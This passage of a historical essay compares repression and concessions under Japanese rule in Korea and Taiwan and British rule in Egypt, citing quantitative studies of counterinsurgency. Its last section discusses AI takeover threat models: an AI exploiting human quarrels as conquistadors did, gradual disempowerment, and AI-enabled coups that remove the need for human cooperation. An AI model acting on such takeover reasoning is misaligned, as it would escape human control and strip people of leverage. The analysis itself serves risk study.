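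For each of 159 Russian artillery strikes on a village, Lyall found a similar village that the Russians had not hit at that time. He matched the villages on population, poverty, altitude, the presence of a garrison and other traits, and on the number of insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps in the previous 90 days. He then counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The difference between those two changes is about half an attack per village, or 24 per cent. Strikes that killed people did not provoke more attacks than those that killed nobody.

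The weak point is the 90-day period, which is too short to capture delayed revenge. In *Random or Retributive?*, Souleimanov and Siroky (2016) used ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages in 2001–2005 and found that insurgents took longer to retaliate. After random violence, they struck back in the same area, but at least six months later. After violence that punished a particular village, they waited at least nine months and attacked somewhere else, so that the Russians would not punish their own village again. Both findings can be true, because a strike may reduce attacks from a village for a few months and still lead to more attacks later.

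Most of the burning in Korea was punishment of this second kind. Clashes across the country peaked seven to nine months after the worst of the burning around Chech'ŏn. That would roughly fit such a delay, but the war was also growing for other reasons.

In *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, Zhukov (2022) tries to reconcile the opposing views. He argues that people caught between a government and rebels mostly want to survive, and will support whichever side is more dangerous to oppose. Moderate government violence angers people without protecting those who stay loyal, so rebellion grows. Above some threshold of violence, the rebels lose people faster than they can recruit and the rebellion collapses, even if the government has killed more innocent people than the rebels have.

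He tested this on monthly data for 14 Chechen districts from 2000 to 2012. His model predicts fewer than one rebel attack in a district after a month without government operations, 18 after a month with 100 operations, and fewer than one again after 250. He found the same rise and fall in most of the 71 other countries he examined, from 60 to 96 per cent of them depending on the dataset and method. The fall is less certain than the rise because the average Chechen district saw only 17 operations a month, and few observations are near 250.

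Zhukov's most useful point for Korea is that a government can reach the threshold with much less killing if it knows who the rebels are. In his data, states with many secret police agencies tended to have lower thresholds. Similarly, Japanese killing in Korea seems to have become more targeted, though still far from careful, once the Japanese had posts and informers.

He also comes closest to answering statistically whether rebellion leads a government to tighten control. Using data from 1816 to 2016, he found that states emerging from civil war had substantially more secret police agencies than states after long periods of peace, and that the number began to fall only about 40 years after the war. States emerging from civil war also allowed less free discussion and less travel abroad. More than 75 per cent of governments that created new secret police after a civil war survived for 50 years,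 compared with 47 per cent of the rest.

These correlations may not be causal, because harsh governments may be more likely both to provoke civil wars and to use secret police. Most of the governments in the data were also ruling their own people rather than a protectorate. But the pattern matches Akashi's plan to keep his posts after the insurgents had gone.

Research on protest is less clear. Castro (2024), in *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion*, studied the Chilean protests of 2019 and found that arrests and beatings were associated with more protest and rubber bullets with less. Zeineddine (2025), in *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions*, reviewed a wider literature in which repression sometimes increases collective action, sometimes reduces it and sometimes has no effect. These findings are too mixed to have predicted what effect shooting at crowds would have in Korea in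 1919.

### What made rulers concede

| Case | Resistance | What the ruler gave up | What the ruler kept or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1895–1902 | Armed bands | Army policing, as the fighting eased | Military governors, civil police, joint liability of households |
| Korea, 1907–1910 | Armed bands | Nothing lasting | Kempeitai command of the police, then annexation |
| Korea, 1919 | Mostly unarmed protest | Kempeitai policing, some controls on the press | A larger civil police |
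| Egypt, 1919–1922 | Strikes, protest, sabotage, some killing | The protectorate | A garrison and four reserved subjects |
| Taiwan, 1920s and 1930s | Petitions | Limited local elections | The governor-general's main powers |

Armed resistance did worse than unarmed resistance in these cases, but the comparison is unfair because both armed risings came before the First World War and all the unarmed movements came after it, when empires were short of money and talk of self-determination was widespread. Petitioning, the most peaceful method, won the least. Weapons probably mattered in one way, since they gave soldiers a reason to take over work that civilians had been doing.

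The ruler's need for local people seems to matter more. Britain governed Egypt through Egyptian ministers, and in the winter of 1921–22 it could not find any. Itō had the same need in Korea, but when Koreans refused to serve, Japan could send kempei and their auxiliaries instead. Refusing to cooperate forces a concession only if the ruler cannot replace the people who refuse, or does not want to pay to.

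A costly rising makes a ruler look for a cheaper alternative, which may be a treaty or a denser police force. In 1906 the staff officer Tanaka Giichi complained that two divisions overseas cost nearly as much as four at home. According to Park, he wanted to reduce the garrison, dissolve the Korean army and spend its budget on the Japanese troops in Korea. In 1922 Britain was cutting its army while dealing with Ireland, India and Iraq, and ending its protectorate over Egypt was cheaper than holding the country by force.

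Foreign opinion was the least reliable help. It worried Itō in 1906, but by 1908 he had less reason to care. It embarrassed Japan in 1919 but did almost nothing for Egypt, where the United States recognised the British protectorate that April, in the middle of the rising.

Disagreement among the rulers affected every case except perhaps the early war in Taiwan. Allenby, for example, overcame a reluctant cabinet by threatening to resign. Resistance strengthens whichever side can blame it on the other's policy. In Korea, Itō and the gradualists took the blame for the insurgency, but the army took the blame for the 1919 protests, which Hara could use against it.

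In the short run, resistance was usually followed by more police or troops. The long-term results varied, and rulers gave up formal powers more readily than their means of surveillance.

### Rule by an AI

Some writers on AI have used this kind of history to think about AI systems with power over people. None discusses a protectorate, so applying the Korean comparison to their arguments is an inference.

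Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* is about how such power might begin. He points out that small European forces conquered large societies in the sixteenth century without an overwhelming advantage, using better weapons and ships and an understanding of how to exploit local quarrels. He concludes that an AI might not need to be vastly more capable than humanity to take control. The conquerors also relied heavily on local allies, who made up most of the army that took the Aztec capital. An AI that needed human helpers in the same way would be vulnerable to their refusal, at least at first.

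Two works from 2025 explain why that dependence might end. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work instead, institutions could drift away from human interests without a sudden seizure of power, and citizens would have less to withhold. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about human leaders who use AI to seize power. Leaders attempting this have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with them, but AI systems loyal to one person or a small group could remove that check.

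If this argument is right, strikes and boycotts like Egypt's would lose most of their force against a ruler that relied on AI. Akashi needed thousands of Koreans to find the insurgents, and some of those Koreans ran away. A ruler whose machines could read every message would not need informers, and Zhukov's results suggest that it could suppress a rising with little killing. It might have less reason to concede anything, and it could tighten its control without the visible brutality that embarrassed Japan in 1919.

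The inference from colonial rulers to an AI guardian is weakest on motives. Japan wanted Korea for its own security and profit, and made promises to Koreans mostly to serve those ends. If designers succeeded in making an AI guardian care what people want, it might treat resistance as evidence that it was governing badly, and give way without being forced. Korea, Egypt and Taiwan had no such ruler, so their histories don't test that possibility. If the guardian's good intentions were in doubt, people would have the most bargaining power while it still needed their work and consent.
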